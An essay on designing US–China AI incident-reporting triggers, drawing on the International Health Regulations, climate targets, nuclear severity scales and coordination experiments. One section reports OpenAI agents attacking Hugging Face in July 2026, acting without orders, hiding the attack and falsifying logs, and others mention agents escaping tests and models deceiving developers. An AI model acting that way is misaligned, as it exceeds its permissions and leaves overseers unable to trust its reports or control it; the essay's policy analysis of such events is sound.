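Before 2007, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not oblige China to report SARS when it appeared in the south of the country in late 2002. The current version, in force since June 2007, is much broader. Baker and Fidler (2006) explain in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that it covers any illness that could threaten people's health, whatever its source, so illness caused by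 a chemical leak can count.

Officials who learn of a worrying event have to answer four questions:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If officials answer yes to at least two of the questions, their country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, according to *Global Public Health Security*. They skip the questions for smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and human influenza caused by a new subtype, because a single case of any of these requires notification. The Bahrain Ministry of Health's copy of the decision chart also lists diseases, including Ebola and West Nile fever, for which officials must always work through the questions.

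Suppose nine workers at a poultry market develop pneumonia in one week and three of them die. Tests rule out the usual germs. The impact is serious, and the event is unusual because the workers were healthy adults. With two yes answers, the country has to notify the WHO, even if the illness hasn't spread from person to person and no neighbouring country has stopped buying its chickens. If a laboratory then finds a new influenza subtype, a single case would have been enough to require notification. If the outbreak were instead ordinary winter flu in a nursing home, officials might answer yes only to the question about seriousness, and would not have to report it.

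The rule contains no number of deaths or cases. It also favours reporting, since 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to notification. Officials who disagree about one question will often reach the same decision, because their disagreement changes the result only when exactly one of the other three answers is yes.

### How consistently officials apply the rule

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested the rule on the people who use it. They sent ten invented events to countries' designated WHO contact offices, and 142 of 193 answered. Seven international experts assessed the same events separately.

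For a typical event, 78% of the offices made the same decision. Agreement was high on six events, each of which most offices would have reported. On the other four, only 54% to 60% of the offices chose the most common answer, which is close to an even split. A typical office correctly identified four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but correctly ruled out only two of the four that they did not.

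Officials agreed easily when common sense was enough, as with drinking water full of arsenic. They disagreed over words such as "serious" and "significant". They could not agree whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious, and the regulations gave them no figure to use. The risk of international spread was particularly contentious. In one case of bacteria that resisted every antibiotic, the decision depended on whether the event was unexpected. Resistance has been growing for years, so an official could call the event expected even though it was still alarming.

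In 64% of the offices, officials also broke the rule at least once by making a decision that did not match their own answers to the four questions. This happened in 15% of all decisions, but the experts never did it.

In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) found a similar imbalance. The rule caught 95.6% of the events that countries should report but correctly excluded only 38% of the others. Only about 36 of every 100 events it flagged deserved notification. Health officials can tolerate this as long as the WHO receives few notifications, because its staff can investigate false alarms quietly.

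These results are fairly encouraging for a rule that has to work in nearly every country, but they concern what officials would do on paper. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found the national offices were not yet a major source of early warnings in practice. The researchers suspected that this was due more to barriers inside countries, including poor surveillance and political or economic worries, than to a fault in the rule.

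### Who declares an international emergency

The WHO's Director-General decides whether a country's outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of outside experts. *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations* explains that the Director-General first consults the country concerned, but can go ahead if they still disagree after 48 hours. The committee only advises. In July 2022, nine of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one.

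Until recently the International Health Regulations had only one level of emergency. Tedros declared that emergency for COVID-19 six weeks before he called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the regulations. In June 2024 governments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". According to *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci), the United States had started the process because it preferred strengthening the existing rules to negotiating a new treaty. Other governments then proposed more than 300 amendments, many about poorer countries' access to medicines and money.

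A pandemic emergency must qualify as an ordinary international emergency and also involve a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is very likely to. *To tier or not to tier* notes that this higher level won broad support, while a proposal for an intermediate alert, below a full emergency, was contentious. Governments did not adopt the intermediate alert. They were more willing to agree on a higher alert for a disaster everyone could already see than on a lower one that might embarrass a country early.

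The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. In a joint statement with the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called the amendments' terms "vague and broad" and said that they gave the WHO undue influence over American policy and did too little about political pressure from China. HHS also claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. Experts told FactCheck.org that this was false (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025).

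The complaint about vague terms is better founded, because the new definition depends on phrases such as "substantial" disruption. Governments deliberately chose loose wording so that strict criteria would not delay a response. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, and the amendments took effect for the others in September 2025. The WHO still cannot force a country to report.

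### Why governments report late

Reporting an outbreak can be expensive for a country. A 1994 plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat killed about 50 people, but other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, and estimates of the cost to India approached $2 billion.

A government can have a rational reason not to report an outbreak. Suppose that reporting would stop the outbreak from spreading but cost the country $1 billion in lost trade. If the government stays silent, there is an 80% chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and a 20% chance that it spreads, costing the country $3 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion. Silence then costs the country an average of $0.6 billion (0.2 × $3 billion), which is less than the cost of reporting. But the average cost to the whole world, including that country, is $4.6 billion (0.2 × $23 billion).

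The fourth question in the health rule makes this worse. If officials expect other countries to restrict travel or trade, the rule counts that as a reason to notify, but it is also their main reason not to. Many countries restricted travel from South Africa after it reported Omicron, which probably made officials more reluctant to notify.

The regulations reduce the advantage of silence in two ways. The WHO can use unofficial sources, such as news reports, and ask a government to confirm them. According to Baker and Fidler, countries must also, as far as practicable, report risks they discover in other countries, for example when a sick traveller arrives. A government that expects others to find out has less to gain by waiting. Other countries could also promise not to punish early reporting, but that promise is hard to keep when voters want airports closed.

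### How governments chose 2 °C and 1.5 °C

Climate negotiators set a threshold for the whole world instead of for single events. In the 1970s the American economist William Nordhaus suggested, as a rough first guess, that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate beyond anything in the past several hundred thousand years. Advisers in Germany and Sweden developed the idea, and European environment ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit in 1996. Governments formally accepted it at the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010.

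Small island states had meanwhile campaigned for 1.5 °C, because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable at 2 °C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. They then asked the IPCC to study the lower figure. In 2018 the IPCC reported that 70% to 90% of tropical coral reefs would probably be lost at 1.5 °C and more than 99% at 2 °C. The evidence for a big difference between the two limits was strong, but most of it came after governments had chosen them.

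Reto Knutti and colleagues argued in 2016 that no scientific assessment had shown 2 °C to be a safe level of warming. They were right, but that does not make the goal arbitrary. Scientists can estimate what happens to reefs and coasts at each temperature, but how much loss to accept is a political choice. Island states and large emitters chose differently because they had different things to lose.

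Accepting a common limit did not settle how much each country should cut. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. The table divides that amount in two ways, using approximate figures for 2019 and 2020.

| Country | Share if divided by population (billion tonnes) | Share if divided by recent emissions (billion tonnes) |
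|---|---|---|
| China | 210 | 330 |
| India | 210 | 80 |
| United States | 50 | 160 |

At its 2019 rate, the United States would use up the population share in about nine years and the emissions share in about thirty. India would prefer to divide by population, while China and the United States would both get larger shares if governments used recent emissions. A third method, which subtracts what each country has emitted since 1850, would leave the United States with a negative share.

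The Paris negotiators avoided this argument by letting each country set its own target, so no country has a specific duty that begins when the world reaches 1.5 °C. The year 2024 was the first to be more than 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and it triggered no obligation. Scientists usually interpret the goal as a long-term average, so one hot year does not breach it, but even a breach would trigger no obligation. The temperature goals help people judge whether the world is doing enough, but an AI agreement modelled on them would set a shared ambition rather than a trigger.

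### Counting computation and testing capability

The simplest AI thresholds in law count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments use this measure because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but people often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-2.

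The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose round numbers that would cover a few of the largest models and exempt the rest, and models don't change in any particular way when they pass either threshold.

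Efficient models can slip underneath. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters in use and by the number of word fragments in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of California's, although the model competed with leading American ones. Belfield acknowledged that the case for counting computation would weaken if algorithms improved a lot.

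American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so a common threshold based on the number of operations used in training might cover more American models than Chinese ones of similar ability. The US government could call that unfair, while the Chinese government could object that any duty tied to large training runs would discourage China from catching up. The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, without setting a computation threshold.

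AI developers have set their own capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, rated a model "High" for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat.

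This threshold is much closer to the actual danger than a count of operations. But two testers could easily disagree about what "meaningful" means. The company also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides what follows and can change its mind. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A rival government could hardly rely on a threshold that depends on what the company's competitors do.

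### When an AI event becomes an incident

Another approach is to require a report after something happens. In 2024 the OECD defined an *AI incident* as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a hospital's AI system prescribes a fatal dose, the event is a hazard if a nurse notices in time and an incident if the patient takes the dose and dies.

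China is not an OECD member, but the World Internet Conference's definition of an incident is very similar to the OECD's, although the Conference does not define a hazard. In 2025 the OECD followed its definitions with a common reporting framework of 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The framework helps people describe an event in the same way, but it does not specify which events one government must report to another.

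AI incident counts would make a poor trigger. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) put the number of AI incidents in 2024 at more than 7,900, using OECD data. The organization's 2026 report, also using OECD data, gives about 2,700 incidents and hazards for the same year. The researchers may have grouped the press reports differently. If two governments had agreed to meet once incidents passed 5,000 a year, they could not have told from these figures whether to meet.

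Current laws on AI incidents mostly apply only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, which would happen some time after the theft. The European rules on serious incidents also generally require harm. Gomez and colleagues would instead escalate three kinds of event immediately, as health officials do with smallpox: AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, stolen weights, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system.

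One procedure for deciding which incidents to escalate uses eight criteria. In a trial on ten cases, it escalated five for international coordination, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. It worked well on sudden, serious events with an obvious cause but had trouble with harms that add up, such as the sexualised fake images that users of the chatbot Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole set might score 4 or 5. SB 53 has no provision for adding events together.

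Gomez and colleagues have a good suggestion for harms that never stop, which is to agree on a normal level and require a report only when harm rises well above it. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a rule that required a report whenever such harm existed would require one permanently. Banks already use agreed normal levels to monitor fraud losses. Doing the same for AI would require companies to count distress in the same way, and so far they don't.

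The ten cases also show how hard it would be to get governments to accept a trigger as neutral. Three of the five cases that the procedure escalated involve operations linked to the Chinese or Russian state. The procedure discarded Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets because it follows existing laws that exclude military systems. A Chinese diplomat would immediately notice this pattern, even though the selection of cases probably reflects the English-language records that researchers can search.

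### Scales of severity

The best-known model for grading accidents is the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only events rated level 7. National authorities rate their own events, mainly to inform the public. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident.

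INES also grades failures that hurt nobody. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain damaged safety equipment but released no radiation, and it was still rated level 3. An AI scale should do the same, because an agent's harmless escape from a test may reveal more about future danger than a harmful but ordinary mistake.

AI has nothing as simple as radiation to measure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers six levels of harm, whose upper limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The researchers chose the starting point so that the results would match sensible levels of harm, which makes the scale less objective than it looks. Its geopolitical examples rise from small trade sanctions at level 1 to nuclear war at level 6.

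The five-level scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes the value judgements easier to see. Its top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion of property damage. Taken literally, that values a life at $100,000, while American agencies commonly use more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The top level also includes a "total surveillance state", and the Chinese government would not sign a scale that might put Chinese policing in the same category as a million deaths.

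Gomez and colleagues admit that such scales encode value judgements and that easily counted harms tend to get more attention. A narrower scale that grades only deaths, disrupted services and failures of control would omit real harms, but rivals in talks would be much more likely to adopt it.

### What the American and Chinese channel needs first

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident. He said the channel would also need technical staff and could survive periods of tension only if each side protected the sensitive information it received.

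A government cannot pass on a warning it never received, and few countries have working systems for reporting AI incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to the U.S. Treasury Secretary. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but a model that behaves dangerously inside a laboratory may not count as one.

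Analysts who spoke to VOA had different triggers in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese hospital's network and left without changing anything, only Triolo's trigger would require a message.

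Triolo's trigger is better suited to preventing a mistaken retaliation, since an intruder can look like a spy even if it harms no patients. But it would also produce far more messages, and each would reveal something about an American company's failures. The governments could reduce the number by limiting the trigger to government systems and critical infrastructure. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

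### The Hugging Face break-in under the health rules

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, from 11 to 13 July 2026, is a useful test of how far the health rule suits AI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

**Was the impact serious?** This question carries over, but "serious" needs a new definition. No deaths were reported, so a health official would probably answer no. A security official might answer yes, because developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, and an attacker who altered those files could reach many computers. The two governments would have to decide whether "serious" includes damage that could have happened.

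**Was it unusual or unexpected?** Yes, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and they tried to hide it. The question works for now, but it will become less useful, as it did for resistant bacteria. If agents escape every month, officials can answer that another escape is expected, even though the danger has grown.

**Was there a significant risk of international spread?** This wording works poorly for AI agents. An infected person has to travel to spread a disease abroad, but an agent with internet access can reach a computer in another country in less than a second. Officials would have to answer yes for almost any agent that gets online, so the answer would not distinguish serious events from trivial ones. It would be better to ask whether the agents entered systems in another country, or whether their developer could stop every copy.

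**Was there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?** This question should be dropped. The United States and China already restrict each other's chips and models because they are rivals, so the answer would be yes before any incident. Asking it would also remind a government what it might lose by reporting.

Read literally, the rule would therefore have required notification, because the answers on unusualness and spread were both yes. But almost any strange event online would get the same two answers. A false alarm in public health takes some of the WHO's time, but Beijing might see an American message about a trivial fault as an attempt to distract it. After several such messages, Chinese staff could stop reading them carefully.

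The deadline would also need to change. The 24 hours in the health rule begin when officials assess the event, so a country in OpenAI's position could have waited until 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. A foreign government whose systems were under attack would need a message within hours, even if the sender could report only that an American company was investigating.

The health regulations include a short list of diseases that countries must always report, and this is the part that carries over best. An agent that leaves a test and enters someone else's computers could go on a similar list, so nobody would have to judge whether the incident was serious. Existing law is less clear about the case. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, even if no one is harmed, and the agents had falsified logs. But the clause also requires evidence of a materially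 greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether there was any.

### Graded levels or a red line

Liu Chong favours levels of response that rise with the risk, because he doubts that anyone can draw a fixed line. The best argument for graded levels is that the early steps can be small. A government that would never halt a company's training run over one worrying test might agree to repeat the test or restrict who can use the model. Graded levels also limit the damage from errors, since a mistake might lead to an unnecessary test instead of an unnecessary ban. If a treaty simply banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean the model was allowed or banned depending on how METR counted cheating.

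When the WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were divided over whether COVID-19 was an emergency. Some wanted an intermediate level of alert, which the WHO did not have. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency a week later.

Graded levels can also lose their meaning. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism. The national level never fell to green or blue, the two lowest, because no official wanted to be the one who lowered it just before an attack. People learned to ignore the scale, and the government abandoned it in 2011.

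The American economist Thomas Schelling made the case for a red line in 1960. He observed that armies in the Second World War had not used poison gas against each other, and that "no gas" was a limit both sides could understand without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The same reasoning supports a line between nuclear and conventional weapons, even though a small nuclear bomb may do less damage than a large conventional raid. A simple line leaves less to bargain over, and each side can see when the other has crossed it.

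In Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed lines of this kind for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Gas attacks and nuclear explosions are hard to hide, but a model's ability to improve itself may be known only to its developer. That ability also comes in degrees, since developers already use AI models to help build the next ones. Schelling's argument depends on a line that both sides can see, so it gives much less support to a red line set at a test score.

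The World Internet Conference combines the two approaches. It recommends quick containment for frequent harms and long-term monitoring for slow ones. For harms that may be widespread and irreversible, it wants developers to test models before release against capability thresholds set in advance, and to keep the means to shut the models down.

Combining a fixed list with graded levels also makes sense for the United States and China, provided that the most demanding duties do not depend on the least reliable numbers. A fixed list suits notification, because sending a message takes little effort and officials can recognise a break-in or a stolen model without a severity score. Graded levels suit test results, which are uncertain and need repeating. An automatic halt to training at a fixed score would be the most demanding duty of all, and it would depend on a figure that, for closed models,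 only one side can produce.

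## Whether shared facts change what governments do

Suppose ten states face a common disaster that they can prevent by spending at least 150 in total. If they spend less, each loses 30. All ten accept the figure of 150.

Paying 15 each is then stable, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own decision. A state that kept its 15 would cause the disaster and lose 30, so the ten need no inspectors. But paying nothing is also stable, because if the other nine pay nothing, a single state would have to spend 150 to save itself 30. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. All the states prefer the outcome in which everyone pays, and each will pay if it believes the others will.

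Now suppose scientists know only that the figure lies between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Once total spending has passed 100, each further unit lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That unit costs the state that pays it 1, but is worth only 0.3 to that state (1% of its loss of 30) and 3 to all ten together (1% of 300). The group would therefore do best to spend 200. But if nine states have paid 20 each, the tenth can save 20 by paying nothing, and the remaining 20% risk costs it only 6 on average. Every state can make the same calculation, so each holds back. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each state does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better by cooperating.

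The width of the range determines which game the states are playing. Each additional unit is worth 30 divided by the width to the state that pays it, so it repays its cost of 1 only if the range is no wider than 30. With a range from 140 to 160, a unit is worth 1.5 to that state, and an outcome where each state pays 16 is stable.

The number of states also matters. If two large states split the same total loss, at 150 each, one more unit would be worth 1.5 to the state that contributed it, even with the wide range. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a related point about China and the United States. If a large emitter is confident that enough others will cut their emissions, it has a reason to cut its own, because its cuts can then prevent the catastrophe. This result is hopeful for AI, where two countries lead, but it assumes that neither expects to gain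 from the other's restraint.

### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

The economist Scott Barrett of Columbia University argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where a catastrophe begins and badly want to avoid it, the threat of that catastrophe is enough to enforce a climate treaty.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people behave this way by having 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a similar game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost about €15. Before buying, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution. The instructions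 did not mention the climate.

Twenty of the 40 groups knew they needed 150 chips, and 18 of them succeeded. In both failures, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. For the other 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after they had bought their chips, and all 20 fell short. These groups had proposed higher totals than the groups that knew the threshold, but they bought about half as many chips.

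In half of the groups, the players also did not know how much they could lose, only that it would be between €10 and €20. This made no significant difference. Governments might therefore be able to tolerate uncertainty about how bad an AI disaster would be if they knew which capability would cause it, but they do not know that either.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested narrower ranges with 300 more students. The theory predicted stable cooperation in this version of the game if the range was no wider than about 16 chips. The table combines the new results with two from the first experiment.

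| Threshold (chips) | Groups that removed all risk of loss | Average chips bought | Chips needed to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 150 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 155 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 160 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 165 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 200 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 and a range of 20, about where the theory predicted. With a range of 10, the six groups that did not remove the risk still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss.

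The researchers assigned players to conditions at random, so the experiments are strong evidence that uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation in this game. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because the players had equal stakes, met once, accepted the experimenters' odds and had no voters or generals to satisfy.

Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which 240 people at an Australian university played a game in groups of six. The game lasted ten rounds, so players could see what the others paid and respond. When they knew that the threshold was $120, a group had a 90% chance, on average, of avoiding the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the chance was 42%, which is low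 but well above zero.

Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. They paid significantly more in the second half than groups that got no news, and their average chance of avoiding the loss was 61%. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 42% and 61% could be due to chance. News that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help. Even the best-informed groups tended to pay slightly too little to be safe, though an extra $2 from each player would usually have been enough.

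AI measurement is far less precise than this, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and nobody knows at what time horizon, if any, a model becomes catastrophic. Two governments would therefore be in a situation like the bottom row of the table, without even an agreed range.

### Reading the same file from two sides

The players in these games accepted the figures they were given, but people in real disputes often don't, even when both sides have the same documents.

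In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of students bargain over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages, taken from a real Texas case, and had half an hour to settle. Delay cost each of them legal fees. If they didn't settle, the outcome was whatever a judge had already awarded after reading the same pages.

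In one bargaining experiment, researchers gave every pair the same file but chose at random whether they learned which side they were on before or after reading it. Of the pairs who learned beforehand, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned afterwards. Knowing their side first evidently changed how people read the file. People who already have a side seem to notice the evidence that helps it.

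Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to test a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. About half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Of these, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award, which was $30,560, differed by an average of about $22,000 without the list and less than $5,000 with it. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

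More information can make agreement harder to reach. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) simulated labour talks in which a failure to agree led to a costly strike. When negotiators received background information about the dispute, their ideas of a fair result became more self-serving, and the more self-serving they were, the longer the strikes lasted. A longer joint report on AI would not necessarily bring two governments closer to agreement.

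The bias also appears outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes it to selective evaluation of information and describes a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides thought it fair to compare salaries with those in similar districts, but the unions tended to list better-paid districts than the boards did. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This is weaker evidence of cause than the lawsuit experiment, since a union that already planned to strike might have listed better-paid districts for that reason.

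The lawsuit experiments suggest that governments should settle their rules before they know whom the rules will hurt. Washington and Beijing could agree on how to count cheating in a test before anyone runs the test on the next model. But they already know which country makes mostly closed models and which makes mostly open ones, so unlike the students who read the file before learning their side, they will have some idea whom a rule might hurt. Jacquelyn Schneider's scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks came closer to the students' situation because they did not reveal whose weapons had gone wrong.

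### How climate negotiators used a forecast

Professional diplomats might handle shared evidence better than students do. During the 2015 Paris climate conference (COP21), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

Each participant first estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C or more than 4 °C. The median estimate for less than 2 °C was 8%, and the conference they were attending adopted the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. The researchers then showed the participants projections from the main climate models for one emissions path, based on countries' pledges, and asked them to estimate the probabilities for that path.

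About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change any answers. Overall, the new answers stayed closer to the policymakers' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. A group of 140 business students in Europe started from similar beliefs and moved further towards the forecasts. Among the policymakers, the negotiators stayed furthest from the forecasts.

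These results do not show that diplomats ignore scientists. Bosetti and colleagues asked them to assume a given path of emissions, but some may have doubted that countries would follow it and answered with the warming they expected instead. Negotiators may also have avoided any answer that departed from their country's official position. The researchers could not separate these explanations. They also did not randomly assign people to be diplomats or students, so the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to negotiating.

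The researchers assigned the charts at random. All the charts showed the average forecast and the range covering 90% of the models, and one version also showed each model's forecast as a separate dot. Policymakers who saw the dots came closer to the forecasts for three of the four temperature ranges, while students responded about equally to every version. A joint AI assessment could likewise show each testing team's estimate beside the average. This would be easy to try, but its authors would need to test the chart on officials rather than students, who react differently.

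The experiment measured what policymakers believed a few minutes after seeing a chart. It did not track what they did in the negotiations, so it cannot show whether those who accepted the forecast went on to support larger cuts.

### Air monitors on embassy roofs

Evidence about what governments do is harder to find, but some comes from air pollution monitoring. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began measuring fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and soon posted hourly readings on Twitter. China's official index did not count fine particles at the time, and it sometimes rated the air as acceptable when the embassy's monitor showed it was dangerous.

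Chinese officials tried to stop the embassy from publishing its readings, even as the government adopted the same measure. In 2009 the Foreign Ministry complained to the embassy that the conflicting numbers would confuse the public. In June 2012 a deputy environment minister said that embassies that published such readings were interfering in China's internal affairs. The embassy kept publishing them. China had added fine particles to its own air standard a few months before the minister's statement, and in January 2013 it began publishing hourly readings for 74 cities. That September it set targets for reducing fine-particle levels.

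This sequence of events does not prove that the embassy caused the change, because Chinese campaigners had been demanding the same data and severe smog covered northern China in January 2013. Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze (2022) used satellite estimates to compare cities where American embassies had begun publishing readings with cities where they had not. Fine particle levels fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in the cities with monitors, which were home to more than 300 million people. For comparison, the WHO recommends a yearly average of no more than 5 micrograms.

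The study's design supports a causal claim fairly well, though less well than an experiment would. The monitors started in different years, so a single event such as a recession is unlikely to explain all the improvements. The improvements were also estimated from satellite data, so local officials could not have produced them by changing their own figures. But the cities were not chosen at random, and embassies may have installed monitors where pollution was already a political issue and the government was about to act anyway.

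A government that adopts a measure also has to stop its own officials from falsifying it. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese air-pollution monitoring stations that replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors. Reported levels of larger particles immediately rose by about 35%, which suggests local officials had been understating them.

The American programme had a different weakness, in that a single government could end it. In March 2025 the United States suspended public access to the data. Achanta and Aung (2025) had used the embassies' readings to study five Indian cities in *Air quality indicators*, and a journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper because other researchers could no longer obtain the raw data. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* notes that the network mattered most in cities with no reliable local measurements.

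### A ranking that governments wanted to climb

From the mid-2000s the World Bank ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Its *Doing Business* report included how many days it took to register a company or get a building permit. The Bank had no power to change these rules, but many governments changed them to rise in the ranking.

Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2019) collected several kinds of evidence that the ranking itself had an effect. Governments made more changes to the rules it measured after the Bank began to publish ranks, and some set up special committees to improve their position. The researchers also ran an experiment with American portfolio managers, because one reason to climb the ranking was to attract investors. They used India as a case study, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a goal of reaching the top 50. India rose from 142nd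 place in the report published in 2014 to 63rd in the 2019 one.

Modi's government said openly what it was trying to do, so the Indian case is convincing evidence of motive. The comparison over time is weaker evidence that the rankings caused the reforms, because the Bank was also lending money and giving advice that pushed countries in the same direction. Governments can also change a rule to score well without improving the economy. The Bank's figures for India came from Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

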